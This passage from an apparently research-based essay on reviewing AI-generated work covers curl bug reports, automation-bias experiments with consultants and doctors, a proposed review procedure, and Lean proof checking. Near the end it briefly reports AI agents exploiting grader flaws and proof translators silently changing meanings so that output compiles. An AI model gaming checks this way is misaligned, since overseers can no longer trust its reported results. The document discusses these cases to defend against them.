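The quality of reports has since improved. By April 2026, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), also on daniel.haxx.se, junk was no longer a problem. The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities was back to 15–16%, although reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025 and nearly all of them involved AI. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that all of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI, and that they were typically accurate but far too long. The end of the bounty may have put off people who only wanted money. But maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend, so better AI is probably a large part of the explanation.

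AI is still poor at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent the curl project 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The maintainers have become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains why they accepted so few.

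Even so, 41 of the 45 findings described something worth fixing, compared with only about 35% of the first 477 reports under the bounty programme, most of which came before AI tools were common. A person who knows little about curl can now send in a genuine bug, which was much harder in 2025. The maintainers, rather than the sender, now have to decide how much the bug matters and whether the fix is safe. This can take them hours or days per report, according to the slides for Stenberg's October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*.

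Contributors without domain knowledge also can't answer the maintainers' questions about what they submit. In a weekly report of 24 October 2026, Stenberg complains about contributors who paste long AI-written explanations of their code changes, and suspects that some of them don't understand what their agent has produced. curl now limits each contributor to two open proposed changes at a time.

### When AI narrows the gap and when it widens it

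Several well-known studies found that AI helps the least skilled workers most. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) cites a customer support study in which novices and less skilled agents solved 30–34% more problems per hour with an AI assistant, while the most experienced gained little. In the paper's own randomised experiment, AI improved everyone's work but helped less-educated participants more. *Verified, not generated* (2026) lists other studies, including an experiment in professional writing and a study of online sales agents in which the inexperienced gained nearly six times as much as the experienced.

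Part of the reason may be that weaker workers use AI more. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Agents with the lowest customer ratings before the experiment used the AI tool at a rate of 39.3%, compared with 18.3% for those with the highest.

In other studies, the better prepared gained more. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 318 university students. Those from higher-ranked universities or with more prior knowledge tended to use AI more critically and benefit more from it.

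*Verified, not generated* offers a convincing way to reconcile these results. AI levels when it supplies the expertise that weaker users lack, or when the task is one it does reliably well. The customer-support assistant, for instance, had learned from the conversations of the most successful agents, so novices received tested answers. AI widens gaps, or does harm, when users have to decide for themselves what to accept. In one study, Kenyan entrepreneurs received open-ended business advice and had to choose which of it to follow. (Consultants in another experiment did worse with AI on a task beyond its abilities.)

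A small calculation shows how both can happen. Let w again be the AI's success rate, and r the chance that the person who receives an unsound deliverable catches and repairs it. The chance that the final version is sound is then

w + (1 − w)r,

and the gap between an expert and a novice is (1 − w) times the difference in their values of r. Suppose that without AI an expert does the task well 60% of the time and a novice 30%. Suppose also that the expert can repair 70% of the AI's unsound deliverables and the novice 10%.

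| | Expert | Novice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| With AI, w = 40% | 82% | 46% | 36 points |
| With AI, w = 50% | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
| With AI, w = 90% | 97% | 91% | 6 points |

With these numbers, AI widens the gap if it succeeds less than half the time and narrows it if it succeeds more often. Both people do better with AI in every row, so the widening would not show up in a study that measured only the novice's improvement. The calculation assumes that w is the same for both people, but an expert would probably raise it by giving better instructions. It also assumes that nobody makes a good deliverable worse, although some of IG's technologists apparently did.

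The same reasoning fits the other cases in this section. Claude Code is good at writing code, so a programming background made little difference for Anthropic's users, but an accountant still has to specify which reconciliation rules are needed. At IG, the AI's outlines were good enough for anyone to use, but its drafts needed an editor who knew the genre. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, AI enabled novices to produce complete notebooks but not to recognise a meaningless accuracy figure. As models improve, w rises and some of these gaps should close, as has largely happened with finding bugs in curl.

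Other researchers stress different conditions. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025), a conceptual paper, argues that AI reduces the advantage of expertise on simple tasks and amplifies it on complex ones. This is broadly compatible with an explanation based on AI's reliability, since AI is usually less reliable on complex tasks, but a long calculation can be complex and still suit AI perfectly. Ma and colleagues mention time as another condition. Earlier research suggests that AI narrows skill differences when people are in a hurry and benefits experts more when they are not, perhaps because experts then have time to use what they know.

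Skill in using AI may matter more than knowledge of the subject. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports an experiment in education in which fluency with AI predicted performance better than grades or prior knowledge did. Novices could overtake others if they were good at getting what they needed from the AI, and gained much less if they weren't. But IG's technologists, whom Candelon and Bojinov describe as highly capable with AI tools, wrote the weakest articles. Skill with AI probably helps most when the AI already has the relevant knowledge and the user only has to extract it. It helps less when the model lacks a fact the work needs, such as how many orders a furniture maker's customers cancelled.

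Seniority doesn't settle who should direct the work either. The evidence is mixed on whether senior engineers adapt more readily to agents, so Alenezi calls this common belief a hypothesis in *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026). A senior engineer may also know little about the problem at hand, as in Anthropic's example of the unfamiliar programming language.

### How knowledgeable people direct an agent

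In the study by Ma and colleagues, experts were more likely to split the task. Five participants, four of them experts, began by exploring the data and dividing the work into steps. Their notebooks averaged 65% for validity, compared with 51% for the nine participants who pasted the brief into the agent. One data scientist had the agent start with a simple version and add complexity gradually so they could follow it. Working this way left less finished within the 30-minute limit, and the five averaged 18% for completeness, compared with 82% for the nine who pasted the brief.

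People who know the domain also define what counts as finished work. Alenezi argues that the scarce skill in directing agents is writing a specification precise enough to carry out and then spotting output that is plausible but wrong. The furniture maker's sales manager, for instance, could have told the agent to use the invoiced amounts and to show that last year's figures add up to $10.2 million before making a forecast.

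Precise instructions let the agent do more on its own. In Anthropic's data, a typical instruction from an expert led to 12 actions and about 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice. Experts in Ma and colleagues' study more often kept control, but the participants were working with unfamiliar data. One expert, who steered the agent closely during the study, said that in everyday work they read only the summaries. People who already know what the result should look like can delegate larger pieces of work.

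Finally, experts question assumptions. All four participants who gave the agent critical guidance at the review stage were experts. Two novices tried to compensate for their lack of knowledge by reading most of what the agent wrote, but one said they "cannot really pick out issues", and both notebooks scored 38% for validity. Two others had the AI check its own work, and their notebooks were 100% complete, but both had label leakage. Asking "Where did the labels come from?" directs the agent to the weak point, which a request to check everything doesn't do. According to Stenberg, the people who are best at finding vulnerabilities in curl work in a similar way. They know the protocols, the program's design and the code, and they look for places where these don't match.

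People who don't know the subject can copy some of these habits, but not quickly. One designer spent the whole session asking the agent sensible questions about the method, but had built almost nothing by the end and could not recall the details afterwards. It is often faster to ask a colleague who knows the subject before the agent starts, and put the answer in the brief.

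## Reviewing AI work: what people catch and miss

A good brief prevents some mistakes, and a reviewer has to find the rest. On simple freelance jobs, one round of expert feedback turned about a fifth of failed AI deliverables into acceptable ones. But in experiments, consultants and doctors often accepted wrong answers from AI, especially when the answers came with sources that seemed to support them.

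### Twenty minutes of expert feedback

In *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three AI agents 322 real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 acceptance criteria for each job and marked the deliverables against them. A job counted as complete only if the deliverable met every criterion the freelancers had labelled critical or important. When an agent failed, it could try again with the freelancers' comments on each criterion. A round of feedback took about 20 minutes on average, according to VentureBeat.

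| Model | Completed at first attempt | Completed after one round of feedback | Share of retried jobs rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Upwork's most striking figure is for data science, where feedback raised Claude Sonnet 4's completion rate from 64% to 93%. There were only 14 data science jobs, so the gain was four jobs. In engineering and architecture, with 91 jobs, the same model's rate rose from 56% to 60%. VentureBeat also reports that completion rates rose by "up to 70%", which is a relative gain. GPT-5's rate rose by 14 percentage points, which is about 70% of its low starting rate.

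Some of these jobs might have passed at the second attempt without any feedback, because an agent's work varies between attempts. Yi and colleagues ran no second attempts without feedback, so they can't separate the effect of feedback from this variation. They also told the freelancers to write criteria that take no more than a minute or two to verify, so the results are little evidence about faults that take longer to find, such as the wrong column in the furniture forecast.

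Upwork chose simple, well-defined jobs priced under $500, which make up less than 6% of the value of work on its platform. The agents had few tools and no web access, so feedback could not help with a job that required looking something up. All three models date from 2025. Newer ones would probably complete more of these jobs at the first attempt, but their remaining failures might be harder to fix. Upwork also has a commercial interest in the result, since its business depends on clients hiring human experts.

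### Consultants with a misleading case

Unlike the freelancers at Upwork, people who use AI in their own work usually have no list of faults to look for. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants had good reasons to try hard, because their results could affect their bonuses and the firm told supervisors which consultants had come in the top 20%. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training materials on how to prompt it.

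About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks about launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 was good at such tasks. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders scored their answers 30–34% higher.

The other half had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what its figures meant. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion unless the consultant guided it.

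| Group | Correct answer | Average time | Coherence of the argument (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| With GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| With GPT-4 and training | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

On average, consultants with AI were right 19 percentage points less often than those without it. (This is the "19% less likely" in the paper's abstract, but the relative drop is about 23%.) Training did not prevent this drop. The trained group did worse than the group that had only GPT-4, though that last difference could be due to chance.

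The graders who scored coherence did not know the right answer, much like a manager reading a recommendation. On average, they gave unaided consultants 5.3 for wrong answers and 6.0 for right ones, but they gave wrong answers written with AI about 7. A manager who chose the best-argued recommendation would therefore often have preferred a wrong answer written with AI to a right one written without it. These averages are rough, because only about 20 of the unaided consultants got the case wrong.

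The experiment used a single case, chosen to mislead a model that is now more than three years old, and the consultants were early in their careers. It can't show how often AI misleads consultants, and a current model might well solve the case. But capable, motivated people did worse with AI on a kind of task that most of them could do without it.

Dell'Acqua reported a similar problem in 2022 in a field experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Yao (2026) writes in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that recruiters in the experiment who had a high-quality AI tool disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving. This fits Feigh's point that people may become less vigilant when automation is usually right.

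### Doctors and planted errors

Researchers can measure over-reliance more directly by planting errors in the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

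Doctors given error-free ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The loss on the three cases with errors was probably about twice as large, since the other three had none. The doctors could ignore ChatGPT, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. A doctor would also expect a good model to make errors in far fewer than half of cases.

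Long experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Experience also can't help people who don't read the agents' output, like the expert in the study by Ma and colleagues who ran out of time before doing so.

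### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested whether sources solve the problem by letting people check the AI's answer for themselves. In the study, 46 doctors who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the doctor first chose an answer alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA, with passages from guidelines and a textbook. The doctor judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then keep or change the original answer.

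Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. (Some of this improvement may come from thinking about the question a second time, since no group did that without CORA.)

The doctors' judgements of the citations were useful. When most of the doctors who rated a question thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer, CORA was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But these judgements also led doctors astray. In 48 cases, a doctor started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one:

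| The doctor's view of the citations | Cases | Doctor kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None supported CORA's answer | 25 | 23 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 23 | 8 (35%) |

No passage could have shown that a wrong answer was right. Chanda and colleagues suggest that many passages were about the right disease or drug but lacked the specific fact needed to answer the question. They conclude that such a citation may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

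The table is based on few cases, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, so the passages that seemed supportive may have come with harder questions, on which doctors would have been less sure anyway. The doctors were also expected to answer all 16 questions in only 20 to 30 minutes and were told not to look anything up elsewhere.

### When review makes the result worse

A reviewer can also reject or spoil a good answer. The previous section's formula for the chance that the final version is sound assumed that this never happens. If s is the chance that the reviewer spoils a sound deliverable, the formula becomes

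w(1 − s) + (1 − w)r,

where w is still the AI's success rate and r the chance that the reviewer catches and repairs an unsound deliverable. Review improves on the AI alone only if

r/s > w/(1 − w).

When the AI succeeds half of the time, review raises the success rate as long as the reviewer is more likely to repair an unsound deliverable than to spoil a sound one. At a success rate of 85%, repairing has to be 5.7 times as likely as spoiling, and at 95% it has to be 19 times as likely. Suppose a reviewer repairs 40% of unsound deliverables and spoils 10% of sound ones. If the AI succeeds 85% of the time, this review lowers the success rate to 82.5% (0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.4).

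Something like this happened to the dermatologists. They did not adopt CORA's answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they were wrong and CORA was right. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. By rejecting CORA's advice, they missed 61 right answers and kept 31. The counts imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, five percentage points more than the doctors who used it.

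Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did better at creating content than at making decisions. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found the same difference within the work of a single profession.

Newer trials are more favourable to AI assistance for doctors, but doctors with AI still don't clearly outperform AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials. In the 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care than those without it, but took longer.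 In the 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors with AI didn't clearly outperform AI alone in either trial.

These results don't justify dropping review. Most of the experiments used written cases that contained all the information, whereas in practice a doctor can examine the patient and a sales manager can call the accounts department. A rare error may also outweigh many small improvements. But a reviewer who wants to overrule a generally reliable AI should have a specific reason, such as a source or a recalculation, because overruling it on a hunch may well make the result worse.

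### What prompts people to check

In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. In one open question, they asked whether people check results from AI, and if so why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they rarely or never check.

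Many people who check AI's work have seen it make mistakes or don't trust it. Others check when the subject is important, the work is for a client, or an error would embarrass them. People who don't check mostly said they trust AI, use it only for unimportant things, or think checking would defeat the purpose. One explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Some had checked at first and stopped as their trust grew.

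The most common method, which 25% mentioned, was to compare the answer with other sources, using search engines, websites and the links the AI supplied. A few compared several AI tools or asked a human expert, and some read the result for relevance, tone and grammar. People may exaggerate how careful they are in their own accounts. The accounts also cover all uses of AI, from casual questions to work.

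About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that this may lead people to skip checking when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot. The problem could grow as AI improves. Suppose 15 in 100 deliverables are bad, and nine of these look odd. A reviewer who investigates only the odd-looking ones, and does it perfectly, catches 60% of the bad deliverables and misses six. If a new model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so that seven in 100 are bad and only one of these looks odd, the reviewer catches 14% and still misses six.

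People may also notice some kinds of fault more readily than others. Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, analysed 172 cases in which first-year software engineering students reported intervening to deal with an AI's output. In 74.4% of them the output didn't suit the task, for example because it was too generic or too complicated. Only 16.9% involved an error of fact, logic or format. The course emphasised design, where suitability matters a great deal, so the assignments may partly explain these figures. But the students could report only the problems they noticed, and a beginner can more easily see that a text is too long than that it is wrong.

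Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they are right. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* compared experienced and inexperienced clinicians. Participants were right 62.5% of the time when an AI tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% when it suggested a wrong one, but their confidence did not follow the tool's accuracy. Yao describes experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people adopted AI suggestions with little scrutiny and felt more confident even after the AI had made mistakes.

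A warning about a specific case can help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating with a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, which the researchers calculated from the judgements of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The benchmark figure probably mattered less, because it doesn't show which recommendation to doubt.

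### A procedure for review

The results of these experiments suggest five steps for reviewing AI work: forming a view before reading it, tracing the key claims to their sources, recomputing a sample, checking the assumptions before the presentation, and deciding whether to fix or redo the work. None of the experiments tested a complete review procedure, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

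Before reading the work, a reviewer can note roughly what a sound answer would look like. The furniture maker's sales manager might write that last year's revenue was about $10 million, so any forecast above $11 million needs an explanation. This takes a couple of minutes and would have exposed the $12.6 million forecast at once.

The evidence for this step is indirect. Yao cites research in which doctors reflected more critically when a system's output conflicted with their own assessment, and more superficially when it agreed. Someone who has no assessment of their own can't notice a conflict. In the consultants' experiment, 84.5% of those without AI formed a correct view, which suggests that most of those with AI could have too. But the dermatologists all answered before they saw CORA's advice, and in 17 of 48 cases they still gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong. That study had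 no comparison group that saw the advice first. The 2026 trial in *AI Consilium* found that AI helped in either order, so the order may matter less than expected.

A reviewer can **trace the key claims to their sources** by picking the claims on which the conclusion depends, opening each source and finding the relevant passage. A source can exist and cover the right subject without supporting the claim, so a useful test is whether someone who had read only the passage would arrive at the claim. If a memo cites a report for the claim that Polish shop rents fell by 8%, the reviewer needs to find that figure in the report and check that it refers to the right cities and year.

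Tracing claims to their sources is the best-supported step. Looking up the references would have caught Deloitte's invented books and many of the false cases in court filings. The dermatologists resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when they judged that no citation supported it. They resisted much less often when a passage only seemed to support the advice, so careless checking is risky. The AI's own explanation is not a substitute for reading the source. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which AI explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. No experiment here compares reviewers who trace claims with reviewers who don't, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

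**Recompute a sample.** The reviewer chooses some of the figures, preferably from different parts of the deliverable, and works them out again from the original records. This step has no direct evidence from the experiments above, and the case for it is mathematical. If a share p of the figures is wrong and the reviewer recomputes n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is about

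1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5% of figures are wrong, a reviewer who checks a random sample of 20 has about a 64% chance of finding an error. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is about 18%. Sampling can reveal widespread carelessness but will often miss a single slip, so the reviewer should always recompute the few figures the decision depends on.

Where a reviewer starts checking matters as much as how many figures they check. Recomputing the furniture forecast from the agent's own table would confirm every figure even if the table were wrong, so the reviewer has to go back to the order records.

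**Checking assumptions before polish.** The reviewer first asks which data the agent used, what it left out, how it defined the main terms, and which assumption would change the conclusion if false, and leaves comments on wording and layout until later. The consultants' experiment gives good evidence that polish is misleading, since AI made both right and wrong recommendations more coherent. In the study by Ma and colleagues, an assumption about the labels led to meaningless accuracy figures in notebooks that often looked complete. Neither study tested whether reviewers catch more errors when they check assumptions first, so this order is a reasonable inference rather than a finding. It also saves effort, because reviewers avoid correcting captions on charts that have to be removed.

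A reviewer who finds a fault can send the work back with comments, repair it by hand, or start again. Upwork's figures give a rough idea of when comments are worth the time. If a round of comments takes 20 minutes and rescues 23% of failed jobs, as with Claude Sonnet 4, the reviewer spends about 86 minutes per job rescued, which is worthwhile only if doing the job by hand would take longer. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 18%, the threshold is 111 minutes. On tasks like those in GDPval, where review takes much longer, a second attempt needs a success rate of about 28% to break even, so neither rate would be enough.

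Further rounds of feedback may help less. The curve that Yi and colleagues fitted to Claude's results levels off at 57% of jobs, which they attribute to obstacles that feedback can't remove, such as missing tools or data. But they fitted a curve with three adjustable numbers to only three data points, so the 57% limit is little more than a guess. Upwork's chief technology officer told VentureBeat that the agents get better the more feedback people give.

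The kind of fault probably matters more than the number of rounds, though no experiment here tests this. A wrong figure in one table is quickest to correct by hand. A wrong assumption near the beginning affects everything after it, so the agent should redo the work from that point with the assumption corrected in the brief. If the agent lacks a file or program it needs, more comments won't help, and somebody has to supply it or do that part themselves. In the study by Shakiba and Chaffey, students changed the output themselves in 51% of the cases that could be classified and revised their instructions in 28%, but these figures don't show which approach worked best.

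Whichever option the reviewer chooses, they need to compare the corrected version with the previous one. An agent can damage other parts of a file while making a requested change, as happened in the document-editing tests by Laban and colleagues.

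## Checking with tests, proof checkers and other AI models

Software can do part of a reviewer's checking, but how reliable a pass is depends on the software. If a proof checker accepts a proof, the theorem is almost certainly true. A program that passes its tests works in the cases that somebody thought to test. Another AI model's approval of a report is only a second opinion, which can also be wrong.

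### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms of mathematics or from something already proved. For example, to show that the sum of two even numbers is even, a Lean file needs a definition of an even number as one that equals 2k for some whole number k. The proof then writes the two numbers as 2m and 2n and their sum as 2(m + n). A human reader would accept this immediately, but Lean also requires a proof that 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n). If any step is missing, Lean reports an error.

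A proof checker's strictness is useful because people miss gaps. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. Reviewers had been checking it for two months when a question from one of them exposed a critical gap, which took about a year to fix. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude agents took 11 days in 2026 to write a complete proof of the theorem in Lean. The proof has 13 million lines, far more than a person could check by reading.

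An expert can quickly check a proof written for a proof checker, because the expert only has to read the statement of the theorem. In the Xena Project blog post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example from July 2026. An AI model had found a counterexample that settled a 60-year-old question in algebraic geometry. Buzzard refused to read the 12-page explanation and asked for a version in Lean, a proof checker. It came four hours later and was 1,076 lines long. After checking that the file contained only theorems (Lean code can also delete files), Buzzard needed less than five minutes to confirm that the statement used only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library, that it claimed what it was supposed to claim, and that the proof compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it.

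A quick automatic check makes it worthwhile to delegate tasks at which AI usually fails. On GDPval, an AI system had to succeed in about 28% of attempts to save an expert any time, because the expert had to review every attempt. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent solved only 2.5% of the problems, but no expert had to read the failed proofs because the proof checker Lean had already rejected them.

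### The right proof of the wrong statement

Lean can confirm that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody meant, as The Lean Language Reference explains in *Validating a Lean Proof*. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the problem with a theorem from first-year mathematics, which says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For example, the temperature over a day, from midnight to midnight, has a highest point.

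One attempt to write this in Lean leaves out the condition that the set contains at least one point, which makes the statement false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum. Another attempt puts "for every point" before "there is a point", so the statement only means that for every moment of the day there is some moment at least as warm. This is trivially true, because each moment is as warm as itself. Lean accepts both as properly written statements. Anyone who tries to prove the false version will get stuck. The trivial version is more dangerous, because it has a very short proof and Lean will mark it as proved.

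In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI makes such mistakes by asking AI systems to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced a version that compiled for 87.2% of them, but only 57.7% also satisfied two AI judges, which compared the meaning with the original. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the rejected translations were wrong. With access to Lean's error messages, the agent wrote many more statements that compiled, but the judges rejected nearly half of the extra ones. An agent that keeps changing a statement until the errors disappear can easily change its meaning. Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes.

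### The Cohen–Lenstra result

In December 2026 Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from 1984. Whole numbers split into primes in only one way, but this can fail in some larger number systems called quadratic fields. A finite group called the class group measures how badly it fails. DeepMind's case concerns the number of elements in the class group whose fifth power is the identity. This number is always 1 or a power of 5, and Cohen and Lenstra predicted that it would average exactly 2 over all imaginary quadratic fields. The corresponding result for 3 dates from 1971, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026).

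Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes how Cogentic, a system of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, found the proof. The mathematician Carlo Pagano, the only human collaborator, guided Cogentic and also used another AI system, Aletheia 2. The proof and a companion result fill 261 pages across two papers. Cogentic also wrote the main theorems and their proofs in Lean, which accepted them without extra axioms.

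A referee would normally need months to go through 261 pages of new number theory. With a Lean proof, an expert can start with the statement and the definitions behind it. For instance, there are infinitely many imaginary quadratic fields, so "average" needs a precise meaning. The usual approach is to average over all the fields up to a certain size and see what happens as that size grows. If a Lean file listed the fields in some other order, its proof might be correct but about a different average. Somebody who knows the subject has to confirm that the file uses the usual definitions. DeepMind posted the papers first and said the Lean files would follow, which will let outside number theorists check the definitions themselves.

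### A checked theorem with an unchecked explanation

A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a simple example. The polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of this, which factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That can't be right, because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked the model to write the proof in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true all along, but a user who took Lean's acceptance as a verdict on the original argument would have gone on believing a false one.

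Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. In one step of the written version, controlling four additional derivatives of a function is enough, while the closest theorem in the Lean files requires five. Lean has therefore checked a weaker intermediate result, with a somewhat different argument. The main theorem still holds, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to use the stronger intermediate result elsewhere can't rely on Lean for it.

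Silent corrections are most likely where the original is wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that it had changed the meaning of 2% of the correct steps and 18% of the incorrect ones. Often the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the system repaired it because the Lean version wouldn't compile otherwise. The system had been instructed to keep the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

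Lean itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw that let the security company's researchers prove that an empty piece of text was not empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, so they could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean displayed its usual blue check marks. The trick used a shortcut that relies on compiled code, and the kernel was not at fault. A command that lists a proof's axioms revealed the trick. Lean's developers fixed the flaw within five days.

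Such bugs matter more when an AI agent writes the proof, because agents sometimes exploit flaws in a grader, as DeepMind's agents did on 34 mathematical problems. The Lean Language Reference treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. A person writes the intended statement in a separate file, and comparator confirms that the submitted proof has exactly the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and, in the strictest setting, is accepted by several independently written kernels. Anthropic used comparator to match its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem against the one in Mathlib. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard also had an agent list every line that was neither a definition nor part of a proof, and he read the roughly 100 lines it found.

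### Code that passes its tests

A Lean proof about a program requires an exact statement of what the program should do in every case, and few clients could write one. Tests need only the expected results for particular inputs.

In March 2026 METR published a study of whether software maintainers would accept AI-written code that passes automated tests. Four maintainers from the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents and decided whether they would merge each one. The changes were attempts at real tasks from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of them had passed its tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change.

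Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% counted as 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests would not have been merged. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones, which seems reasonable, since they didn't know whether a human or an AI had written each change.

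The maintainers rejected changes mainly because they had poor code quality (for example, they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions), broke another part of the program, or didn't properly do what the task required. Tests can't easily detect poor code quality, but they are supposed to catch the other two faults. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models, and the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 came mostly from better code quality.

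A failed test was better evidence than a passed one. The other 31 changes, covering 27 tasks, failed the tests, and the maintainers found a valid change among them for only one task. A reviewer with little time could therefore send failing work straight back to the agent and read only what passes.

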